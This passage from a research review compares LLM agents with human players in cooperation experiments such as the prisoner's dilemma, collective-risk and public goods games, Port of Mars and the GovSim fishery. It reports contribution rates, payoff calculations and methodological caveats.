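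In the same study, people were also better than the models at exploiting a predictable opponent. People beat two simple programs at rock-paper-scissors, while the models on average beat one and lost to the other. Newer models may not have this weakness, since Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) found in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* that frontier models can play the game with more strategic depth than people.

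### Fixed and changing partners

In an experiment by Montero-Porras and colleagues (2022), people cooperated in 56.1 percent of rounds with a fixed partner but in only 28.5 percent with changing partners. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) used these results as the human baseline for five small open models, each of which played 100 rounds in both conditions.

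None of the models showed a drop in cooperation like the one in humans. Qwen 2.5 cooperated in every round of both conditions, and Falcon's cooperation rate stayed above 87 percent. Gemma's rate fell the most, from 93 to 88 percent. Llama 3.1 and Phi cooperated more with changing partners, and Phi's rate rose from 28 to 50 percent.

These numbers warrant caution. The "changing partner" was an agent without memory, and the program merely told the model under test that its opponent would change. Qwen earned 300 points in 100 rounds, which is possible only if its partner also cooperated every time. So Qwen never had to respond to a defection, whereas people with changing partners met many defectors.

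The labels and their order may also have affected the result. Gao and Raffo called cooperation "Blue", listed it before "Yellow" and asked for a single letter, B or Y. A small model that always picked the first option would get a perfect cooperation score without considering the payoffs. Randomising the labels and the order of the options, as Affonso did, would have ruled this out. Gao and Raffo also ran no significance tests, so small differences like Gemma's may be noise.

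Larger models had shown a similar pattern two years earlier. In *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents*, Han, Battu and colleagues (2024) placed GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agents on a ring, where each agent had two, four or six neighbours. An agent that cooperated gave up 10 points per neighbour, and each neighbour received two, four or six times that amount. In the original experiment with people, participants sustained cooperation on a fixed ring when this multiple was greater than the number of neighbours. A fixed ring lets cooperators cluster, so most of what they give goes to other cooperators. People's cooperation declined when the experimenters kept reshuffling the neighbours.

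GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time whatever the payoffs and the number of neighbours. GPT-4 responded to the payoffs. It cooperated a lot when it had two neighbours and the benefit was high, and much less as the number of neighbours grew. But it cooperated more with reshuffled neighbours than with fixed ones, whereas people did the opposite.

Han and colleagues ran each condition five times and told the models to pretend to be human participants in a prisoner's dilemma. Naming the game may have prompted the models to draw on their training data about it instead of reacting to their neighbours. That could explain a weak response to the network, but not why GPT-4 responded to payoffs and still showed the opposite of the expected effect of fixed neighbours.

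### A 600-person network experiment with nine models

The most detailed comparison of this kind is *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026). It reuses the data from a large earlier experiment in which people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma on two networks. One was a lattice of 625 people with four neighbours each, and the other was an uneven network of 604 people with between two and sixteen neighbours each. In a control condition, the experimenters rewired the connections after every round.

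Players chose one action per round and played it against all their neighbours. Two cooperators got 7 points each, a defector facing a cooperator got 10, and players got nothing otherwise. The dilemma is mild because a player gets zero against a defector either way, so a player who expects a neighbour to defect loses nothing by cooperating with that neighbour.

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues gave nine open models the same networks and payoffs, and called the two actions "green" and "brown" to make the game harder to recognise. Each round, an agent saw what its neighbours had done in the previous round and how much they had earned. The models behaved very differently on the lattice. A version of Llama 4 came closest to the human average, and the researchers used it for the rest of the study.

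Picking the model this way makes its average on the lattice weak evidence that LLMs behave like people. The nine models' cooperation levels varied widely, so one was likely to land near the human average by luck. The results from the uneven network, the differences between individuals and the agents' responses to their neighbours are more informative because they weren't used to choose the model.

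Cooperation among the agents followed roughly the same course as among people. It fell in the early rounds and then levelled off, and the two fixed networks produced similar levels. In a typical round on the lattice, however, the agents' cooperation rate differed from the human rate by about ten percentage points, and the small round-to-round changes matched only weakly.

The agents also differed less from one another than humans did, except on the uneven network with fixed neighbours, where the spread was similar. The next table shows the average share of rounds in which players cooperated, with the standard deviation between players in brackets.

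| Network | People | Llama 4 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed neighbours | 0.368 (0.170) | 0.291 (0.069) |
| Lattice, changing neighbours | 0.292 (0.209) | 0.238 (0.047) |
| Uneven network, fixed neighbours | 0.405 (0.158) | 0.314 (0.148) |
| Uneven network, changing neighbours | 0.322 (0.209) | 0.361 (0.089) |

If 625 identical players ignored their neighbours and cooperated at random 29.1 percent of the time, their cooperation rates after 50 rounds would have a standard deviation of about 0.064. The Llama 4 agents on the lattice varied barely more than that, with a standard deviation of 0.069. The human group, by contrast, included people who cooperated most of the time and people who hardly ever did.

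Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues made a similar check by measuring how far individual cooperation rates would have to shift, on average, to turn the human distribution into another one. On the uneven network with fixed neighbours, the distance was 0.091 for the Llama 4 agents and 0.074 for hypothetical players who all cooperated at random at the human average rate. The random players had an advantage because they started with the right average. A simulation of human behaviour should still be closer to the human distribution than they are, but the Llama 4 agents were clearly closer only on the uneven network with changing neighbours.

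Some of this uniformity comes from the design, which compares hundreds of different people with hundreds of copies of one model. Varying the randomness of the model's answers did not widen the spread, and giving the agents different personas barely changed the results. A mixture of models might match the variety among people better, since the nine models differed so much from one another.

In the table, people cooperated about eight percentage points more with fixed neighbours than with changing ones, on both networks. With fixed neighbours, the Llama 4 agents cooperated five points more on the lattice but five points less on the uneven network. Earlier results from small models and GPT-4 also showed no consistent benefit from fixed partners.

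People and agents differed most in conditional cooperation. People became steadily more likely to cooperate as more of their neighbours had cooperated, and their response depended on whether they had cooperated themselves in the previous round. The agents' responses were often steeper and were nonlinear. On the lattice, an agent's chance of cooperating again after cooperating typically differed from the human figure by about 40 percentage points. After defecting, agents, unlike people, became less likely to cooperate as more of their neighbours had cooperated.

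Replacing a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random reduced the error after cooperation to about 26 points. It did not correct the reversed response after defection, so the mismatch can't be due only to the agents being too consistent.

Two groups with such different rules can still have similar averages if the errors cancel out, but the errors may not cancel in a different setting. For example, if a few people in the network became selfish, the effect would depend on how their neighbours responded, which the Llama 4 agents would predict poorly.

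### Agents respond strongly to what a partner does

LLM agents do respond to some features of a game. De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, repeated an earlier human experiment where each participant played 20 rounds with a scripted partner. The partner had a good, bad or unknown reputation, and its face showed cooperative, competitive or neutral emotions. It followed either a generous strategy or an extortionate one, which cooperates just enough to keep the other player cooperating while earning more itself.

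Every model the researchers compared with people responded more strongly than people did to the partner's strategy. They measured this response as the share of the variation in cooperation that the partner's strategy explained, after setting aside the other factors.

| Factor | People | Claude 3.5 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's strategy | 0.183 | 0.957 | 0.318 | 0.717 |
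| Partner's reputation | 0.016 | 0.166 | 0.142 | 0.660 |
| Partner's emotions | 0.015 | 0.012 | 0.114 | 0.030 |

This measure exaggerates the difference, because copies of a model vary less than people do. Suppose a generous partner raises average cooperation by 40 percentage points among both people and models. If the standard deviation among people is 40 points, the partner's strategy explains 20 percent of the variation. If the standard deviation among copies of a model is only 10 points, the strategy explains 80 percent, although the change in behaviour is the same.

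The lower variation in GPT-4o's choices probably doesn't fully explain why reputation affected the model and people differently. For the effect to have been the same, people's choices would have had to vary about eleven times as much as the model's. Average cooperation rates for each type of partner would show the difference more directly.

De Melo and colleagues then tested Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, which can reason at length before they answer. These models relied mainly on strategy and reputation. They also almost always cooperated in a "harmony game", where cooperating earns more whatever the partner does. The older models had not, which suggests that some of their sensitivity to partners was a reaction to social cues regardless of whether the payoffs made those cues relevant.

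Together, the experiments suggest that many models react sharply to a partner's last move, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in Affonso's tests, but much less, or in the wrong direction, to features that make cooperation worthwhile in the long run, such as the chance of another round or a fixed partner. The prompt repeats the partner's moves in every round, but the model has to work out for itself what a 75 percent chance of continuing implies.

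Some models do not fit this description. GPT-5 Nano defected almost regardless of what its opponent had done. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after a defection (22.2 percent) than after cooperation (14.3 percent).

### People playing with an LLM

When a person plays with a model, the result depends on both players, and people may treat an AI partner differently from a human one. *When Trust Collides* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) isolated this effect by deceiving its 30 participants about who their partners were. Each participant played 50 rounds with what they believed was a human, 50 with a rule-based program and 50 with an LLM, but all three partners were GPT-4 Turbo. Participants cooperated 54.0 percent of the time with the supposed human, 47.5 percent with the supposed program and 47.7 percent with the declared LLM.

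People cooperated about six points less with the same model when they knew what it was. The effect came mostly from the men, but the sample had only 15 men and 15 women, so the difference between the sexes may not hold up in a larger study. The participants also could not talk to their partners.

Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, added free conversation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Of the 234 participants, most played with GPT-5.2 and the rest with another person. Each played seven games, which had an 80 percent chance of continuing after every round. Participants earned real money and knew whether their partner was an AI.

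The experiment had four treatments. In three, participants were paired with GPT-5.2 and could not chat, could chat once before each game, or could chat before every round. In the fourth, they were paired with another person and could chat before every round.

Without chat, participants cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49 percent of rounds. One conversation before each game raised this to 84 percent, and chatting before every round raised it only to 85 percent. Participants showed no sign of cooperating less because their partner was a machine. With a human partner and chat before every round, they cooperated about eight percentage points less than they did with GPT-5.2, though that difference was only borderline significant and was no longer clear in the last three games.

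Anwar and Georgalos also estimated which strategies the participants used. Tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until the partner defects and then defects for the rest of the game. The table shows the estimated share of participants following each of the four main strategies.

| Partner and chat | Participants | Both players cooperated | Always defect | Always cooperate | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger |
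|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no chat | 54 | 45% | 40% | 6% | 9% | 40% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before each game | 72 | 81% | 2% | 14% | 8% | 56% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before every round | 54 | 83% | 6% | 40% | 0% | 12% |
| Human, chat before every round | 54 | 69% | 5% | 15% | 40% | 28% |

Chat almost eliminated unconditional defection. The estimates also suggest that people who could chat before every round tended to reciprocate a human partner's moves but to cooperate with GPT-5.2 unconditionally. This second conclusion is less certain, because always cooperating produces the same choices as tit-for-tat or grim trigger until someone defects. When people played with GPT-5.2 and could chat before every round, only 16 percent of rounds followed a defection and could help distinguish these strategies.

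The comparison between human and AI partners has other weaknesses. The two treatments took place at different universities, and participants had 120 seconds to chat with GPT-5.2 but only 40 seconds with another person. No treatment had two people play without chat, so the experiment can't show whether talking helps more with an AI than with a human.

The experiment allows an unusually direct comparison between people and a recent model, because both members of each pair played the same game at the same time. In the treatment without chat, GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of at least 98 percent of games, while participants did so in 50 to 65 percent. When cooperation broke down in that treatment, the person defected first in 99.6 percent of cases.

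GPT-5.2 was less forgiving than people after a partner defected. Without chat, it almost always punished a defection, for 2.4 rounds on average. It often kept defecting until the game ended, so a person could lose its cooperation for good through a single mistaken defection. People punished less often and for 0.5 to 1.5 rounds on average. Akata and colleagues had earlier found that GPT-4 was similarly unforgiving.

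## Group games compared with human data: thresholds, sanctions and random shocks

Two-player games leave out much of what makes cooperation hard in a group. The others may make up for a member who gives too little, or one missing contribution may make the whole group fail. Researchers have tested LLM agents in several group games that people had already played. These games add a target the group must meet or risk a loss, the power to reward and punish, random damage, or one member with more power than the rest.

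### When reaching the target pays

Milinski and colleagues introduced the collective-risk dilemma in 2008 as a model of climate change. Six people received 40 euros each. In each of ten rounds, each player gave 0, 2 or 4 euros to a common account. If the account held at least 120 euros at the end, players kept whatever they had not given. Otherwise, everyone lost that remaining money with probability p.

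Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, had five models play the same game, with units in place of euros, and raised p from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. In the main experiment, all six players were copies of the same model.

The target takes half of the group's 240 units. A group that gives exactly 120 keeps the other 120 for certain. A group that gives nothing keeps 240 with probability 1 − p, or 240 × (1 − p) on average. Reaching the target is therefore better for the group when

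120 > 240 × (1 − p)

which means p > 1/2. At p = 0.1, a player expects 36 units if nobody gives and 20 if everyone gives a fair share of 20. At p = 0.9, the same choice is between 4 and 20.

The best outcome for the group may still require a choice that is bad for one player. Nobody can reach the target alone, so a selfish player who expects the others to give nothing should give nothing too, even at p = 0.9. But as in the ten-player version, a selfish player may gain by completing the target. Giving the last x units leaves the player with 40 − x for certain, while giving nothing leaves 40 × (1 − p) on average, so giving is worthwhile only if x is at most 40 × p. At p = 0.1 the limit is 4 units, and six players giving 4 each would fall far short of the target.

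### People responded to the risk and most agents did not

No human group reached the target at p = 0.1, and groups generally failed at p = 0.5. Half succeeded at p = 0.9, the highest risk. IPS, a news agency, reported that ten groups played at that risk and that the five successful ones barely reached the target. With so few groups, the true success rate at p = 0.9 could be anywhere from about 20 to 80 percent.

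The agents gave almost the same amount at every level of risk. The table shows each player's average contribution, out of 40 units, and how often groups reached the target.

| Model | Given at p = 0 | Given at p = 0.1 | Given at p = 0.9 | Target reached at p = 0.1 | Target reached at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.2 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 100% | 100% |
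| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 80% | 70% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 31.9 | 38.2 | 100% | 100% |

Every model except Grok gave about a fair share at every risk level above zero. Every model except GPT-5.6 Luna also gave at zero risk, when players keep their money whether or not the group reaches the target.

Four of the five models reached the target more often than people did at p = 0.9, which makes them look more cooperative by success rate. But the same four also reached it in most games at p = 0.1, where players can expect to keep more by giving nothing. Gemini players ended those games with 20 units each, compared with an expected 36 if they had given nothing.

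The human players had one more reason to give, because the experimenters spent the money on a newspaper advertisement about the climate if the players reached the target (*Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*). The agents' prompt described the money as gone. That makes the agents' generosity at low risk more surprising, since people with a real cause to support still fell short of the target.

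### Giving that cannot help anyone

Games with zero risk are a better test than games with low risk. A cautious player might pay to avoid a 10 percent chance of ruin, and a kind player might pay to protect the others. Neither has a reason to give at p = 0, because giving makes the giver poorer and benefits nobody.

One possible reason is that the agents took the target as an instruction. The prompt called the pool a "climate account", described the loss as a "disaster" and set a target that the group "must" reach, but did not give the agent an objective. When Huynh and colleagues replaced the loaded words with neutral ones, the four models still contributed. They then added an opening that placed the agent in a paid experiment and told it to care only about its own final cash.

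| Model | Neutral wording, p = 0 | Goal stated, p = 0 | Goal stated, p = 0.1 | Goal stated, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Claude and Gemini almost stopped giving at zero risk, and Qwen reduced its giving sharply. GPT-5.6 Luna instead gave little at low risk and a fair share at high risk. Its groups reached the target in none of ten games at p = 0.1 and in nine of ten at p = 0.9, the closest any model came to the human pattern.

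The version with a stated goal is arguably the fairer comparison with people, who know from the start that they can take money home. The results also suggest that some of the difference between people and agents comes from how researchers describe the task. However, Huynh and colleagues tried only one wording of the goal, which encouraged selfishness. They did not test a prompt that told agents to maximise the group's earnings, so it is unclear whether the change came from having a clear goal or from having a selfish one.

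The original prompt hinted twice at an equal split, once by explaining that the target meant an average of 2 units per player per round. When Huynh and colleagues deleted both hints, no model gave less. Qwen's average contribution rose from about 18 to 35 units, and Grok's reached 40. However, one rewording that kept every rule cut Grok's average to about 21.

### Partners who follow a script

In a group of identical agents, an agent that adapts to its partners can look just like one that always gives 2. Huynh and colleagues therefore seated one agent with five players that followed a fixed script, without telling the agent about the script. The agent does best by giving nothing if the five always give 0, because its own 40 units can't reach the target, and also if they always give 4, because they reach it without help.

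The models gave something in every one of these 500 games. But an agent needs a few rounds to see what its partners are doing, so what it gives after the outcome is settled is more informative. When partners give nothing, the outcome is usually settled after round 6, because even the maximum of 24 units in each remaining round would add only 96. The last column below averages the games in which partners always gave 0 and those in which they always gave 4.

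| Model | Given when partners always give 0 | Given when partners always give 2 | Given when partners always give 4 | Given after the outcome is settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8 | 21.1 | 15.3 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.9 | 20.0 | 10.9 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 20.0 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.9 | 18.1 | 20.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.7 | 29.9 | 32.9 | 13.7 |

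Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna almost stopped giving once further contributions were pointless. Qwen and Grok kept giving, which no belief about their partners could justify. Poor arithmetic may explain some of this, because the prompt listed every past contribution without a running total.

Qwen also gave the most to partners who gave nothing, which is the reverse of conditional cooperation. This may have been an attempt to make up the shortfall alone, which the rules made impossible.

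The title *Cooperation Without Adaptation* is too strong for most of these models, because they did adapt to their partners. For all but Grok, the type of partner explained between 69 and 92 percent of the variation in giving. Risk, including its interaction with the type of partner, explained at most 5 percent. It would have explained half for a player who always chose the best response. This resembles the two-player results, in which many agents reacted to a partner's moves but hardly to the chance of another round.

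### One missing payment in the last round

Qwen's groups reached the target in only two of 110 games. Their members gave 2 units in nearly every one of the first nine rounds, which brought the pool to 108, but 95 percent of them gave nothing in the tenth. All 110 groups would have reached the target if every player had repeated its ninth-round contribution.

Giving and then missing the target leaves a player worse off, on average, than giving nothing. At p = 0.9, a player who has given 18 units when the target is missed has a 10 percent chance of keeping the other 22, for an expected payoff of 2.2. Giving nothing from the start has an expected payoff of 4, and reaching the target yields 20.

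Many human groups also narrowly missed the threshold. Abou Chakra and Traulsen (2012) call this the worst possible outcome in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*. People's contributions to public goods also tend to decline over time. But Qwen skipped the last payment as often when the group needed it as when the others' fair shares were enough. Its choice seems to have depended on which round it was, not on how much was in the pool.

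One such agent can make an otherwise successful group fail. All-Gemini groups always reached the target, but five Gemini agents with one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games. A group that aims for exactly 120 has no margin if one member stops contributing. Five Claude agents with one Qwen agent succeeded in all 30 games because the Claude agents gave slightly more than their share.

### Correct answers and unchanged play

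Huynh and colleagues also asked some agents, in separate calls during the game, which of two plans would earn more on average. In one plan, the agent gave 2 every round and the group reached the target. In the other, the agent gave nothing and the group missed it.

Claude answered correctly every time, Gemini 99 percent of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 84 percent. At p = 0.1, they nearly always answered that giving nothing earned more. Yet the same players' contributions barely changed with the risk, averaging 20.1 units at p = 0.1 and 20.3 at p = 0.9. Qwen answered that giving nothing earned more at every level of risk, but still gave its usual amount.

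The questions were easier than the game because they set out both plans and their outcomes, whereas a player has to think of the alternatives and guess what the others will do. The prompt format may also have mattered. The agent had to output only its decision when making a move, but when answering a question it was barred only from adding text after the answer, so it could work the answer out first. Asking the agent for a short calculation before each move would show how much of the difference the format explains.

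### Habit or caution

Huynh and colleagues use "default" to describe agents' nearly constant giving under a fixed prompt, and they don't claim to know its cause. They suggest that models may work out an equal split for themselves because it is an obvious solution, or that post-training may have taught them to contribute their share unless told otherwise. Either would produce cooperation that looks human when risk is high and wasteful contributions when risk is low.

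The main rival explanation is risk aversion, meaning a preference for a certain amount over a gamble with a higher average. Economists often describe it with a number, γ, that is 0 for someone who cares only about the average. If the value of ending with w units is proportional to w^(1 − γ), for γ below 1, a player prefers a certain 20 to a 1 − p chance of 40 when

20^(1 − γ) ≥ (1 − p) × 40^(1 − γ)

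which works out as γ ≥ 1 − log₂(1 / (1 − p)). At p = 0.4, a γ of about 0.26 is enough. At p = 0.1, it takes 0.85. From 1 upward, losing everything is infinitely bad, so the player would accept the certain 20 at any positive risk.

A very cautious player could therefore give 20 at every risk level above zero and still answer the payoff questions correctly, because those questions asked about averages. GPT-5.6 Luna fits this description under the original prompt, and Claude and Gemini fit it when they are given a goal. All three also stopped giving when it was pointless.

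Caution can't explain the giving at zero risk under the original prompt, or Qwen's and Grok's contributions after the outcome was settled. It also doesn't easily explain why GPT-5.6 Luna dropped from 20.0 to 7.7 units at p = 0.1 when the prompt stated a goal, because the gamble was the same. A default that models fall back on when the prompt states no goal explains more of the results, but for most models that default is weak if a short paragraph can change it.

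All this evidence comes from ten games per condition with five relatively cheap models. The Qwen and Grok versions tested do not reason at length before answering. The strongest models of late 2026 might respond to the risk without further prompting.

### Agents reward where people punish

An agent that habitually gives might still do badly if its partners exploit it. Human groups deal with exploitation by punishing it, and *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether LLM agents do the same. It adapted a human experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) in which players choose between a group with sanctions and a group without.

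Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent picked one of the two groups and decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to that group's project. The program multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and split the result equally among its members. When all seven agents were in one group, each token contributed returned only about 0.23 tokens to the contributor.

Members of the group with sanctions then received another 20 tokens, which they could keep or spend on rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, while each token spent on a punishment took three from the target. The table gives the averages; free riders are those who gave 5 tokens or fewer.

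| Players | Tokens given | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Free riders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% | 1.66 | near 0% by the end |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.71 | 100% | 0.06 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.88 | 59% | 0.50 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.34 | 98% | 0.05 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 98% | 0.00 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.57 | 70% | 0.88 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.07 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
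| o3-mini, low effort | 9.28 | 43% | 0.22 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.24 | 48% | 0.08 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 28% | 0.60 | 69% |

Llama 3.3, the best conventional model, matched people's contributions, and the other three gave about 3 to 5 tokens less. The human figure for choosing sanctions comes from the final rounds, after many people had switched to them, while the models' figures cover the whole game, so Llama's immediate preference for sanctions looks more unusual than the table suggests.

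People punished more than they rewarded, and every model did the opposite. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues question whether the models understand deterrence. But there were no free riders among the conventional models, so they had few obvious targets for punishment. Punishing also destroys four of the group's tokens, while rewarding only moves one from one player to another. To test whether agents can deter exploitation, researchers would have to add a few scripted free riders and see whether the agents punish them.

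The reasoning models, in the bottom five rows of the table, gave less than the conventional models, and several free-rode heavily. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues quote an explanation from o1-mini with the conclusion that giving nothing earns the model the most where nobody can impose sanctions. References to the game's selfish equilibrium were 32 percentage points more common among agents whose cooperation declined than among those whose cooperation grew.

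Self-interested calculation is thus a plausible cause of the lower giving, but the experiment does not isolate it, because the reasoning models also differ from the others in other ways. When only the effort setting changed in o3-mini, contributions rose with more reasoning, from 9.28 to 12.57 tokens. The high-effort result and the o1-preview result each come from a single run, so neither trend is secure.

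Reasoning models also did better than their ordinary counterparts in a repeated commons. The two findings may have the same cause. A selfish player who thinks ahead in a commons sees that taking too much now leaves less to harvest later. But the same player usually does best in a public goods game by giving nothing, unless giving wins rewards or keeps others giving.

### Random damage in Port of Mars

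Port of Mars is closer to the disrupted orchard, because the group has to maintain something that random events keep damaging. Five players run a settlement whose shared infrastructure starts at 100 points of "system health" and loses 25 each round. Each player has ten blocks of time per round to spend on upkeep, which restores one point per block, or on collecting cards that earn personal points. If system health reaches zero, everybody loses.

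Wear alone therefore requires an average of five blocks per player, or half their time. Event cards bring dust storms, crop failures and occasional good news. The group normally draws one card per round, but two when system health falls below 65 and three when it falls below 35, so the effects of neglect can compound. Players don't know which events are possible.

Janssen, Balakrishna and colleagues (2024), in *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*, ran an online version with students at Arizona State University, who could chat throughout and compete for a $1,000 prize. Groups were more likely to survive if their members cared more about others' outcomes and if they communicated more. The topics they discussed did not explain the differences in survival.

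Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments*, used Gemini 1.5 Flash for all five players over nine rounds. To make the agents differ, they gave each one a social value orientation, a measure of how much a person weighs others' gains against their own. The measure is an angle, where 0° means caring only about one's own gain. Angles below about −12° count as competitive and those above about 57° as altruistic. Each group had one agent at each of −15°, 0°, 15°, 30° and 60°.

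These groups survived in 81 percent of games, which Slumbers and colleagues describe as significantly higher than the human survival rate. Without the planning meeting that opened each round, they survived in 71 percent of games.

The higher survival rate is weak evidence that agents cope better with shocks, because Slumbers and colleagues chose which agents played and always included an altruist. The 60° agent spent about seven blocks per round on upkeep and the −15° agent about three, and settlements collapsed when the more generous agents cut back. Groups with a wider range of angles, reaching down to −30°, did worse. The agents also held a meeting in every round, while people could stay silent, and silence was associated with failure in the human groups. A fair test would match each agent's angle to that of a real participant and keep the original groups together.

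A separate comparison tested whether personas reproduce differences between people. In an earlier card-game version, Janssen and colleagues had used a survey to sort players by cultural values. Slumbers and colleagues turned each category into a one- or two-sentence persona for the agents. The table shows how often players used "dirty" cards, which earn points but damage the settlement, and how much they spent on upkeep.

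| Cultural values | Dirty cards, people | Dirty cards, agents | Upkeep, people | Upkeep, agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualist | 14.3% | 15% | 51.4 | 13 |
| Egalitarian individualist | 14% | 13% | 52.5 | 17 |
| Hierarchical communitarian | 11.5% | 7% | 51.7 | 34 |
| Egalitarian communitarian | 8% | 4% | 47.5 | 32 |

The agents reproduced the human order of the four categories for dirty cards. On upkeep, people in all four categories spent about the same, but the communitarian agents spent roughly twice as much as the individualist ones. The human upkeep figures deserve some caution, because a note beside the results lists them as unavailable.

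The agents seem to have acted out their descriptions, whereas people's survey answers did little to predict how they would share the work. An agent told that it values the community has little else to go on, but a person with the same values also sees that the settlement is about to collapse and may contribute to repairs for entirely selfish reasons. Simulations built on such personas could therefore exaggerate how much a group's survival depends on who is in it.

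### When one player has more power

Most comparisons give every player the same options. Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011) studied people in a commons where one player, the "king", moves last and can take everything that remains. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, ran a version with LLM agents. Four players share a pool of 120 dollars. Three "peasants" can each take up to 30 dollars, and the king then sees what they took and decides how much of the rest to take.

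The 19 human kings took $18.16 on average. GPT-4o took $17.40 and o3 took $12.60, but Llama 3.3 took $60.00 and GPT-4o-mini took $72.60. The human peasants apparently left about $13 of the $30 each could have taken, so a human king took roughly a quarter of the remaining $70. GPT-4o-mini took 96 percent of what its peasants left.

Borah compared only the agents' first round with the human game, because people played just once. But the agents knew that up to twelve rounds would follow and that whatever remained would double, up to the 120-dollar limit, so they had a selfish reason to hold back that the human kings lacked. GPT-4o's apparent restraint matched the human figures, but this is weaker evidence of human-like behaviour than it seems. The same incentive makes the greed of the smaller models more striking. Groups of Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o-mini agents had preserved the pool for all twelve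 rounds when everyone had equal power, but with a king their pools collapsed within about two rounds.

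## Simulations of agent groups under disruption

In the most direct tests of how LLM agents cope with disruption, researchers have exposed groups of agents to greedy newcomers, shrinking resources, changing partners and random errors, and recorded when cooperation broke down. These simulations have no human players, so they can show how agent groups fail but not whether people would do better in the same position.

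### The GovSim fishery

Several of these studies build on GovSim, the Governance of the Commons Simulation. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) had five copies of a model share a lake with up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents privately choose how much to catch. The program carries out all five choices at once and reveals them, and the agents then discuss what happened. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the fishery collapses for good. A full run lasts 12 months. GovSim could also take human players, but Piatti and colleagues tested only models.

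Because the stock doubles, a group can always take half of it without doing lasting damage. With a full lake, that is 10 tons per agent each month, or 120 over the whole run. The limit falls with the stock, so if a shock halved the stock to 50 tons and everyone still took 10, no fish would be left. If everyone stopped fishing for a month instead, the lake would be full again.

Most of the 2024 models failed without any shock. Groups of Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 70B, for example, ended with exactly 20 units per agent, which means they took the entire stock in the first month. GPT-4o did best, surviving all 12 months in eight of 15 runs (53.3 percent). Those runs also included two games with the same arithmetic but different stories, one about sheep on a pasture and the other about factories polluting a river.

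The fishery alone was easier than that figure suggests. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) reran only the fishery, and GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and DeepSeek-V3 survived in every run. They then tested a version in which the agents shared a house and had to remove trash as it piled up. Of the eleven models they tried in both versions, three always preserved the fishery and eight always kept the house livable.

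The arithmetic was the same, so poor calculation can't fully explain the failures. Agents in the trash version sometimes discussed taking turns, a familiar way to share household chores, while agents in the fishery version never did.

### A greedy newcomer

Piatti and colleagues tested GPT-4o's resilience by adding a selfish agent. Four agents first had three months to settle on a sustainable catch. A fifth then joined, with instructions to maximise its own profit and no information about the earlier months. The survival rate fell from 53.3 to 33.3 percent, and the average run lasted 6.6 months instead of 9.3.

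The drop was from eight of 15 runs to five of 15, which could easily be chance. The effect on fairness was larger, with equality of earnings falling from 94.4 to 71.7 on a scale where 100 means equal shares. Some groups got the newcomer to take less. In one run, it took a large catch in its first month, then cut back after the others talked to it.

Piatti and colleagues also switched off the monthly discussion for the four models that had survived in more than a tenth of their runs. They report that communication reduced overuse by 21 or 22 percent (both figures appear in the paper). Overuse measures how often agents took too much, not how often the stock collapsed. Discussion can't help a group that empties the lake in the first month, because the first discussion comes after the first catch.

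Curvo and colleagues created a similar disruption without a selfish prompt by mixing models that preserve the lake with GPT-4o-mini, which overfishes. Four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent survived in every run. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, the group survived in one run in three, and with three or four, it never survived. But four GPT-4-turbo agents with one GPT-4o-mini agent also never survived, and lasted 3.7 months on average.

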